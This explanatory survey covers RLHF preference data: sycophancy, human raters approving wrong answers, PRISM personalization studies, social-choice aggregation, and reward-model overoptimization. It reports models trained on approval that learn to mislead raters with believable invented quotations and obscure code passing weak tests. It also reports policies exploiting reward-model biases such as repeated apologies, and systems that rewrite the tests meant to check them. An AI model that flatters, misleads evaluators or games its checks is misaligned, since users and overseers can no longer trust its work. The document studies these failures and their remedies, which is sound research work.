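Raters in Anthropic's data only slightly preferred responses that agreed with the invalid claims in the table, while Arena's voters strongly preferred them. Community Alignment's raters, who came from five countries, showed almost no preference for agreement overall. Therefore, not all human raters reward flattery, and a developer can reduce the problem by choosing who labels the data and what they are asked.

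Preference training may not be the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks at each stage of training. After the models had learned to imitate example responses, but before preference training, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models had only three to eight billion parameters. The comparison would also miss any indirect effect of earlier raters' choices if the example responses came from chatbots that had themselves been trained on preferences.

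### Training a model on raters' approval

For two tasks, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a model and then asked people whether its answers were right. None of the experiments described above did this.

In the first experiment, a model read a question about a long story, picked one of two answers and argued for it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the story, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the whole story at an ordinary speed would have taken about 15 minutes.

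In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem from a coding competition. Ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and they could write their own tests and run the program. A program counted as correct only if it passed every benchmark test for its problem (34 on average). In both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts.

The team used PPO to train two models with about seven billion parameters. For the story questions, it tried a general reward model trained on Arena votes and a task-specific one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, it had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark.

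Raters then judged 250 answers from each model before and after training, without knowing which was which. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose:

| | Stories, general reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong (%) | 40.8 → 48.2 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted (%) | 46.7 → 70.2 | 41.0 → 65.1 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

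With the task-specific reward, raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs after training (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Raters' comments and the answers themselves suggest that training made a model's arguments more consistent and its invented quotations and statistics more believable. Before training, a model might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the programs also appeared harder to read and less likely to contain the obvious slips that raters looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let the rater find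 the mistake.

### Problems with the story experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the original paper's code. The code cut each story to 482 tokens during training. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, so the model being trained had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward model did not see the story at all, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right. When they reran the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

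They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text may not fully explain the original result.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited the information intentionally, because human raters can't check long documents either. This is a reasonable description of raters with three minutes per story. But the published paper presented the setup as ordinary training and did not mention the cuts, and a developer would normally avoid training on questions the model has no way to answer. The experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate when the reward can't measure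 accuracy, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

The programming result is harder to dismiss, although the code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions there too. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues retrained only the story model with the general reward and did not repeat the human study.

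*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with different measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluators' top rating. On a test set about a marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and statements that were true but misleading.

### Finding hidden preferences automatically

Researchers who test for assertiveness or flattery must first suspect that these features matter. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found features without choosing them in advance. They converted both responses in a pair into embeddings and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from a short list of features. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in a typical pair.

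A language model reads five response pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ, such as "uses emojis." Another model checks the description on 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much the feature changes a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Across seven datasets, these features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over guessing.

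On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points, and the pairs where this feature was strongest mostly involved correct refusals of toxic requests. In Anthropic's data, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points, which fits the earlier finding on assertiveness. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered it by 34 points. The raters were mostly politically centrist or left-leaning, and examples suggest that they objected because the topic was irrelevant to the user's question. A reward model could still learn to penalize the topic where it is relevant.

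The method also lets a developer find and correct the pairs responsible. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, training on the corrected data raised a reward model's score from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss elsewhere.

This approach is less useful for finding factual errors that raters miss. The team removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method can show that raters like confident responses, but it can't show whether a particular confident response is false.

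### What more comparisons cannot recover

A developer might hope that enough labels would average out raters' mistakes. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* explains why this can fail. It assumes that raters have limited attention and that some differences take more effort to see than others. For responses A and B, the log-odds that a rater chooses A are

η + β(R(A) − R(B)).

Here R is the quality the rater would assign after careful thought, β is how much of the difference in quality the rater notices, and η is any habit that favors one response regardless of quality, such as choosing the first one shown. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which η is zero and β is the same for every pair.

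Suppose raters split evenly between two medical answers. The answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous error that nobody noticed, which would make β zero. The Bradley–Terry model gives both answers the same score in either case. A million more labels would make the estimate of the split more precise but would not show which explanation is true. The paper proves more generally that, for any set of quality scores, some combination of attention and habits reproduces the observed choices exactly. A larger reward model can't solve this because the labels don't contain the missing information.

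Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose the true qualities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. B and C might be nearly identical except for an obvious slip in C, while A takes an unfamiliar approach that is hard to compare with either. With β at 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2 for B against C, raters prefer A to either alternative 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. If they compare each pair 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. The Bradley–Terry model puts B first because it ranks options by total wins when every pair is compared equally often.

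Low attention, even when it is above zero, also increases the number of labels needed to tell which response is better. That number grows in proportion to 1/β², so halving the attention quadruples it. Arena's votes contain preference loops that no single set of scores can reproduce and that exceed sampling noise. Uneven attention could cause these loops, but so could differences between the visitors and prompts involved in each matchup.

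### Remedies for rater error

If raters miss an error because it is hard to see, adding more raters may make the group more likely to accept the wrong answer. Suppose each rater independently accepts a certain wrong answer 70% of the time, about the rate for the story questions after training with the general reward. A majority of three would accept it 78% of the time.

Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained raters and paying them for accuracy, but did not test this. The raters in the programming experiment had relevant experience, ten minutes per program and a bonus for correct verdicts, but still accepted almost half of the trained model's wrong programs. The study did not test whether longer time limits or stronger programmers would have prevented these errors.

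Tools can help if raters use them. Skywork's human labels became much more useful when raters had to look up factual claims and run code. The crowdworkers who missed most of the factual errors in assertive responses had also been told to search, but their pay gave them little reason to spend time on it.

Developers can also collect correctness labels separately from preferences. Wen and colleagues retrained their models with a reward for correct answers only. Correctness improved, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose much less than under the original rewards. The models' arguments about the stories became less convincing because the reward did not cover the arguments, and raters often said they were unsure. A developer who wants clear explanations would therefore have to reward them too.

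Sharma and colleagues estimated how much a scorer that always ranked truthful responses highest would reduce sycophancy. They told a model to flatter users, then used either this ideal scorer or Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the reward model's picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% of the ideal scorer's. No such ideal scorer exists for most questions. An easier change, adding a request for truthful answers to the reward model's input, gave a smaller improvement.

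A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One probing method had detected deliberately planted flaws in programs almost perfectly, but when applied to the trained model, it did no better than chance on the wrong programs from the approval experiment.

Automatic tests can replace the rater's verdict on programs, but only if they are thorough. In the programming experiment, the reward was based on two easy automatic tests, and the model learned to pass them without solving more of the problems. When the team rewarded only programs that passed every test in the benchmark, the model solved more problems and raters became better at judging how confident to be in their verdicts.

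## PRISM: what people say they want and what they reward

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong. One may want a chatbot to take a side on abortion, while the other wants it to stay neutral. Most preference datasets can't show such differences because they don't record who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links each rating to the person who gave it and to that person's own account of how an AI system should behave.

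### Who took part and what they did

In late 2023, the team recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. The British and American samples, of about 300 people each, roughly matched their national populations by age, gender and ethnicity. The rest came from 33 other country studies. Everyone spoke English, and the full group was disproportionately White, Western and educated.

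Participants first filled in a survey, where they used sliders to rate how important it was for an AI system to be factual, creative, safe and so on, and wrote a short set of instructions for it. Most people rated factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness highly, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether responses should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the answers covered most of the scale.

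Each participant then usually had six conversations: two on any topic, two about something important to them and two about something controversial. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the highest-rated model. The software recorded each rating as a score from 1 to 100, which participants couldn't see. Unlike InstructGPT's raters, participants received no instructions about what makes a response good. The team told the models to stay within 50 words so that length would affect the ratings less.

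No model suited everyone. In the American sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three random others. Non-White Americans also tended to be worse off when 100 randomly drawn White Americans picked the model than when a representative group of 100 did.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to test whether people reward the qualities they call important. They measured 12 text features in 29,347 opening responses rated by 1,396 participants. Seven features stood in for qualities in the survey, such as varied vocabulary for creativity, and the other five, including length, were not covered by the survey. The researchers compared responses to the same message from the same person and adjusted for which model wrote each one. The table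 gives the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in some of the features.

| Feature of the response | Stand-in for a surveyed quality? | Change in rating (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | Yes | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes | +1.58 |
| Cautions and caveats | Yes | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | No | −2.14 |

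Length had the strongest association with ratings despite the 50-word limit. Together, the five features missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins. This doesn't prove that people reward length for its own sake, because participants also judged longer responses to be more factual and informative, and some of those responses probably were.

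The researchers then tested whether people who gave a quality higher priority also rewarded it more. They found no such link with the text stand-ins, where the average effect was 0.00 points. They next replaced each stand-in with other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response, such as how creative they had found it. With these opinions, a one-standard-deviation rise in a quality added 0.85 points more to the rating when a person's priority for that quality was one standard deviation higher.

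The first result is weak evidence that people don't know what they want, because most of the stand-ins were poor measures. For example, the number of figures and names in a response hardly predicted how factual participants found it. The second measure also has a weakness. The 21 models' reputations for different qualities were highly correlated, so a model that people found creative usually also seemed factual. But the effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, which suggests that people's priorities do reflect something specific.

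Participants who had asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in other conversations, including later ones. Their relative priorities on the survey did not predict how much weight they gave length.

Personal information did little to help predict which of two responses a person would rate higher. A simple model trained on everyone's ratings together, without personal information, was right on 65.8% of pairs. Of the kinds of personal information added, a person's written feedback from other conversations helped most, raising accuracy by 0.13 percentage points. Adding survey priorities gave no detectable improvement, and adding demographics and experience with AI lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the simple model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

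However, the weight on length varied between people, with an average of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 on the researchers' scale. If those weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses. But six conversations per person are too few to identify which participants did. Weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with weights from the other half, and the same thing happened in simulations where the differences between people were real.

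### PRISM-X: the same people two years later

The reanalysis predicted old ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a personalized model can also write responses that people like better. The study took place in September 2025 with 530 of the original participants, from 52 countries, and 92% agreed that the instructions they wrote in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

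Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which. The first was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, unchanged. The second was a copy trained on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings with direct preference optimization (DPO). A third copy also learned ten artificial tokens for each participant, which the system placed before that person's messages. Its loss was a weighted average of the DPO loss with the person's own tokens and the loss with a generic set, so it learned both shared and individual preferences. The fourth was a Llama model whose instruction prompt described the participant.

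| Model | First choice after one response (%) | Rating after a conversation, compared with unchanged Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8 | +5.78 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5 | +4.33 |
| Unchanged | 22.0 | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.61 |

Most of the improvement came from training on the pooled ratings. Learning individual preferences added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, and its lead in first choices was borderline statistically significant. The models with a description in the prompt did badly partly because they wrote shorter responses. They were also small by current standards, so the result doesn't show that descriptions fail in the best commercial models.

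Length affected the other results too. Each additional 100 characters in an opening response raised its odds of being the first choice by 57%. After adjusting for length, the individually trained model kept a significant lead over unchanged Llama, while the pooled model's lead shrank more. Some of the benefit of personalization therefore seems to come from something other than longer responses.

Training also made the models more flattering. On ten-point scales, an LLM judge scored the two trained models 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for behaving like a friend. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with more of either trait, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Because the analysis combined the two trained models, it doesn't show whether individual training increased flattery more than pooled training did.

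The team also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. When it read a participant's four conversations, it identified that person's favorite model 40% of the time, while guessing would get 25%. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy fell to 32%. It also favored the model listed first 45% of the time and the one listed last only 7%. Overall, its rankings still put the four models in roughly the right order. Simulated users may help a developer compare methods, but they are a poor test of whether a model suits a particular person.

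### A mild majority against a strong minority

A reward model that scores every response on one scale has to combine the preferences of raters who disagree. Suppose that, out of 100 users, 60 value response A one unit more than B, and the other 40 value B five units more than A. If everyone votes sincerely, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Yet choosing A benefits its supporters by 60 units in total, while choosing B would benefit its supporters by 200, and the labels don't record this difference.

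Training a policy on these scores can make it produce the majority's preferred response almost every time, even when the majority is modest. If A and B begin equally likely and the drift penalty is β = 0.1, the optimal policy writes A about 58 times as often as B, or about 98% of the time, although 40% of users strongly prefer B.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this could happen with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. A reward model trained on their choices gives lower scores to responses that mention the grants. This slightly helps most users but badly harms those who need the aid.

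More comparisons would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Numerical ratings record strength of preference, and a regression model trained on them learns the average. But people use rating scales differently, and developers shouldn't always satisfy strong preferences. The paper warns that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

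### Pooled training as a Borda count

With more than two responses, the outcome also depends on which alternatives raters see. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each response by how often raters prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

The result assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally likely, and a model that can give each response any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the loss is as low as possible, changing any one score slightly cannot reduce it further. For each response a, this requires

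average over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = average over b of P(a beats b).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side increases with r(a), so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and generalize across responses, so they only approximate this ranking.

Suppose the comparisons now include C, a slightly worse copy of B. The 60% who like A rank the responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

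| Response | Wins against A (%) | Wins against B (%) | Wins against C (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 20 |

B now gets the highest score, although 60% still prefer A. The Borda count favors broadly acceptable responses, and B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that this rewards bland responses over distinctive ones. They also point out that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the ranking can depend on how many copies happen to be in the data.

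If A's supporters all falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. A developer can also put A first by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, because A wins both of its contests. Halpern and colleagues show that this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which PDO uses to choose instruction prompts.

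### When a score overrules everyone

Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred response gets the higher score. A Borda count meets this requirement, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley–Terry training can violate it when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. In the proof, each rater's preferences also come from a weighted sum of those features, so the model could represent any single rater perfectly. The theorem also covers many other loss functions. It shows that some sets of comparisons cause the failure, but not how often real ones do.

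*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with a one-rater example. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, and the rater cares twice as much about warmth. Response A is much more detailed than B and equally warm. Response C is slightly warmer than B and less detailed by the same small amount, so the rater prefers C to B. If the model's weights have a limited total size, training puts almost all of it on detail, because that best explains the large differences between A and the other two. The model then ranks B above C.

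Disagreement between raters can limit the weights in a similar way, because training penalizes large score gaps when some raters chose the other response. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters. They prove that the guarantee holds for weighted sums, but only for an idealized dataset where the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. Their theorems don't cover the large networks that developers normally use.

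When a developer combines a few written principles, as in Constitutional AI, a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher score. This failure may matter more with a few principles than with many raters, who seldom all agree.

### The case for a reward for each person

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that training on pooled preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of raters want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a pooled model serves the 40% badly, even though it could easily give both groups what they want. It serves someone in the minority on formality, detail and tone at once even worse.

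Gârbacea answers the objection that current models already satisfy most people by arguing that satisfied users have never tried a personalized alternative. PRISM-X participants did try one, and on average they rated it only slightly higher than the model trained on pooled preferences. The average could hide larger benefits for people with unusual preferences. Participants may also have asked about the same subjects as in 2023, so the pooled model could have learned what they liked from the topic alone. The evidence supports some personalization, but it doesn't yet show that pooled training serves most people badly.

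Gârbacea acknowledges that personalized systems could manipulate users, reinforce their existing views and make it harder for them to change their minds. To limit these risks, Gârbacea proposes personalizing style, tone, length and level of expertise while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for everyone. Topics that involve people's values would need extra safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has learned about them.

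A person who gives high ratings to flattering agreement may like warmth or may want to hear that a false belief is true, and the rating looks the same in both cases. A reward model trained only on that person's ratings would learn to reward both.

### How reward models handle individual users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. It has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different user and each with a list of what that user wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human graders rated how well the responses met the user's wishes, giving the first kind an average of at least 4.8 out of 5 and the second kind less than 1.5.

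Gemini 3 Flash itself did best, choosing correctly on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. When the researchers gave it the user's list, its accuracy rose to between 98% and 99%, so the pairs are easy for a judge that knows what the user wants.

However, the main test gives the reward model no information about the user, so a score of 76% can't come from understanding individuals. Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance results to wishes that most people share. Differences in general quality may also have raised the score, since graders rated the responses that followed the lists 0.4 to 0.7 points more helpful.

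The more revealing experiment gave reward models ten relevant questions from the user's history. General reward models did worse with these questions than without them. The history helped only when a separate model first turned it into a list of the user's likely wishes. Accuracy then recovered and often exceeded the original level.

It is also unclear whether the benchmark identifies reward models that produce better personalized responses. Ma and colleagues used six reward models for best-of-16 selection and for reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and results was 0.26 for selection and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. These correlations were higher than those for two older personalized benchmarks, but with six models they could easily be due to chance. The smallest InternLM2 reward model had the lowest accuracy of the six, about 54%, but produced the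 second-best results in both tests.

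## Gao, Schulman and Hilton: optimizing too hard against a reward model

PRISM's participants disagreed about what makes a good response, but a reward model can fail even when it learns from one perfectly consistent judge. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some responses, and a developer who optimizes harder against it finds more of them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

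In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before true quality starts to fall. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models that are now old, but later researchers still use their experimental design.

### A reward model in the role of the judge

Tracking true quality throughout optimization takes more human labels than most teams can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as true quality. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred.

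The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with three million to three billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the responses with the gold model. The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

### Two curves for true quality

The team measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Let R be the average gain in gold score, in standard deviations. The curves that fitted best were:

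- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficient a sets how quickly quality rises at first, and b sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it. The team estimated both separately for each method and each reward model.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25. For best-of-n, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples per prompt.

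| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, 16 samples give 79% of the largest possible gain. Using 60,000 samples takes 43 times as much compute as using 1,400 and gives a slightly worse result. The whole gain would disappear at about 200 billion samples, so compute usually limits best-of-n before over-optimization eliminates the gain.

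Reinforcement learning can do more damage because the policy can keep drifting. Its curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or a divergence of 20, where the gain is 1.8. The gain shrinks to 0.8 if training continues to a divergence of 100, and beyond about 150 the policy is worse than it was at the start.

The same divergence reflects different amounts of optimization in the two methods. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence to reach a given gold score. At equal proxy scores, the methods were much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

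Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula also predicted new results well. They chose it using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right for very small changes, because it implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0.

### Why quality falls instead of leveling off

Random errors in the proxy would explain disappointing gains but not a decline. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores two points above average will be only one point better on average, because noise accounts for the other point. But responses with higher scores are still better on average, so more optimization wouldn't be expected to lower quality.

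Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn to always score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers so long that the extra length no longer helps, but the proxy still gives them higher scores.

### Size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models were harder to exploit. The coefficient b fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the team could predict the peak gold score for a given proxy size. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with proxy size.

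More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, while four times as much new data raised it substantially. The larger of the two policies tested gained less because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

At a given divergence, the widely used KL penalty raised a policy's proxy score but did not measurably improve its gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

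### What a simulated judge cannot show

The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not the gap between those labels and what people want. If the gold model overrates confident answers, more confident answers count as a true improvement. In the experiments on raters who approved wrong answers, approval rose while correctness barely changed, which would have counted as success in a simulation that treated approval as the truth.

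The gold model may also be wrong about heavily optimized responses. It was trained on people's judgments of ordinary responses, so its scores for very strange ones could be as unreliable as the proxy's. Both kinds of model came from the GPT-3 family and may share some errors, which would make the proxies look safer than they would if humans scored the responses. Human raters also disagree on about a quarter of pairs, whereas the gold model always labeled a given pair the same way.

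Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for policies that can. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes later systems that exploit a judge's known biases or rewrite the tests meant to check their work. A smooth curve fitted to small changes in wording may not predict when a policy will start doing either.

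### When best-of-n improves, peaks or declines

In an auction, the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to best-of-n. Suppose a reward model ranks responses correctly except for the 1% it scores highest, which are polished mistakes. Best-of-n then picks a mistake whenever the samples include one, which happens about 10% of the time with 10 samples, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

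Khalaf and colleagues describe four patterns, which depend on how true quality changes as the reward score rises:

| True quality as the score rises | Result as n grows |
|---|---|
| Rises throughout | Steady improvement |
| Rises, then falls among the top scores | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls, then rises among the top scores | Decline, then improvement |
| Falls throughout | Decline from the start |

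In the two middle cases, the first phase disappears if the part of the range that causes it is small enough.

The paper also states a theorem that true quality can change direction at most once as n grows, whatever the relationship between score and quality. This holds if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but not in general. Suppose responses are good if their scores fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good response is 41% with one sample, 63% with three, 29% with 25 and 63% with 100. A developer who doesn't know how quality depends on score therefore can't assume that the first peak is the highest.

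### Evidence from newer models

Over-optimization also appears when the true measure is not another reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) used several reward models to select answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known solutions. Performance rose and then fell as the number of samples increased. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar pattern in methods such as DPO, which don't train a separate reward model. Prompt optimizers can also exploit a judge's errors without changing the model.

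In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias repeated the 2022 design to find out how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried up to 8,192 samples per prompt and recorded the highest true gain.

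That gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about a quarter. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the two fitted almost equally well. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted significantly better. Both fitted far better than a gain proportional to M, which explained 57% of the variation for the smallest proxy.

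Aouad and colleagues derive the formula from a simple model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and p is the chance that a given response is relevant to the prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and the best of that many random draws is only so far above average. The formula also suggests how far to let a policy drift. K should grow in step with log M, because a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimization. For best-of-n, this means increasing the number of samples roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

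In the model, comparing some responses reveals nothing about any others. That isn't true of a neural network that generalizes, so the close fit is better evidence than the proof. The fit held fairly well with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the judge's true ranking. But the team did not test human preferences or train a policy by reinforcement learning.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) describes a case of over-optimization during training. A reward model had learned to give inflated scores to responses that contained apologies, and the policy exploited this by apologizing repeatedly until training collapsed. The paper gives no figures for the case, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Faulty updates have also given ChatGPT conspicuous habits.

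### Early stopping and limits on drift

The simplest remedy is to stop at the peak. In the reinforcement-learning example above, stopping at a divergence of 20 instead of 100 more than doubles the gain. But the proxy score is still rising at that point, so a developer needs another measure of quality to know when to stop.

Khalaf and colleagues use a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to choose how hard to optimize. Their method can set the number of samples or adjust a softer version of best-of-n that usually picks a high-scoring response but not always the highest. In one test, they made the proxy misleading only for the 5% of responses it scored highest. With about 50 or more samples, the softer version gave 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. If a proxy is misleading throughout, the best setting ignores it. The method requires true scores only once, but if those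 come from an LLM judge, the judge's errors remain.

When no such measure is available, a limit on drift can crudely substitute for early stopping. It is crude because a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter behavior with little KL divergence. Khalaf and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Thomas Kwa and colleagues that policies can still exploit a reward model despite a KL penalty if extremely large scoring errors are common enough.

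### Ensembles

Reward models trained on the same data from different random starting points make somewhat different mistakes. Suppose three of them give an apologetic response 3.0, 0.5 and 0.4, and a better response 1.2, 1.0 and 1.1. Only the first model scores the apologetic response higher, but that score is large enough to give the response the higher average too (1.3 against 1.1). If the developer uses each response's lowest score instead, the better response wins by 1.0 to 0.4.

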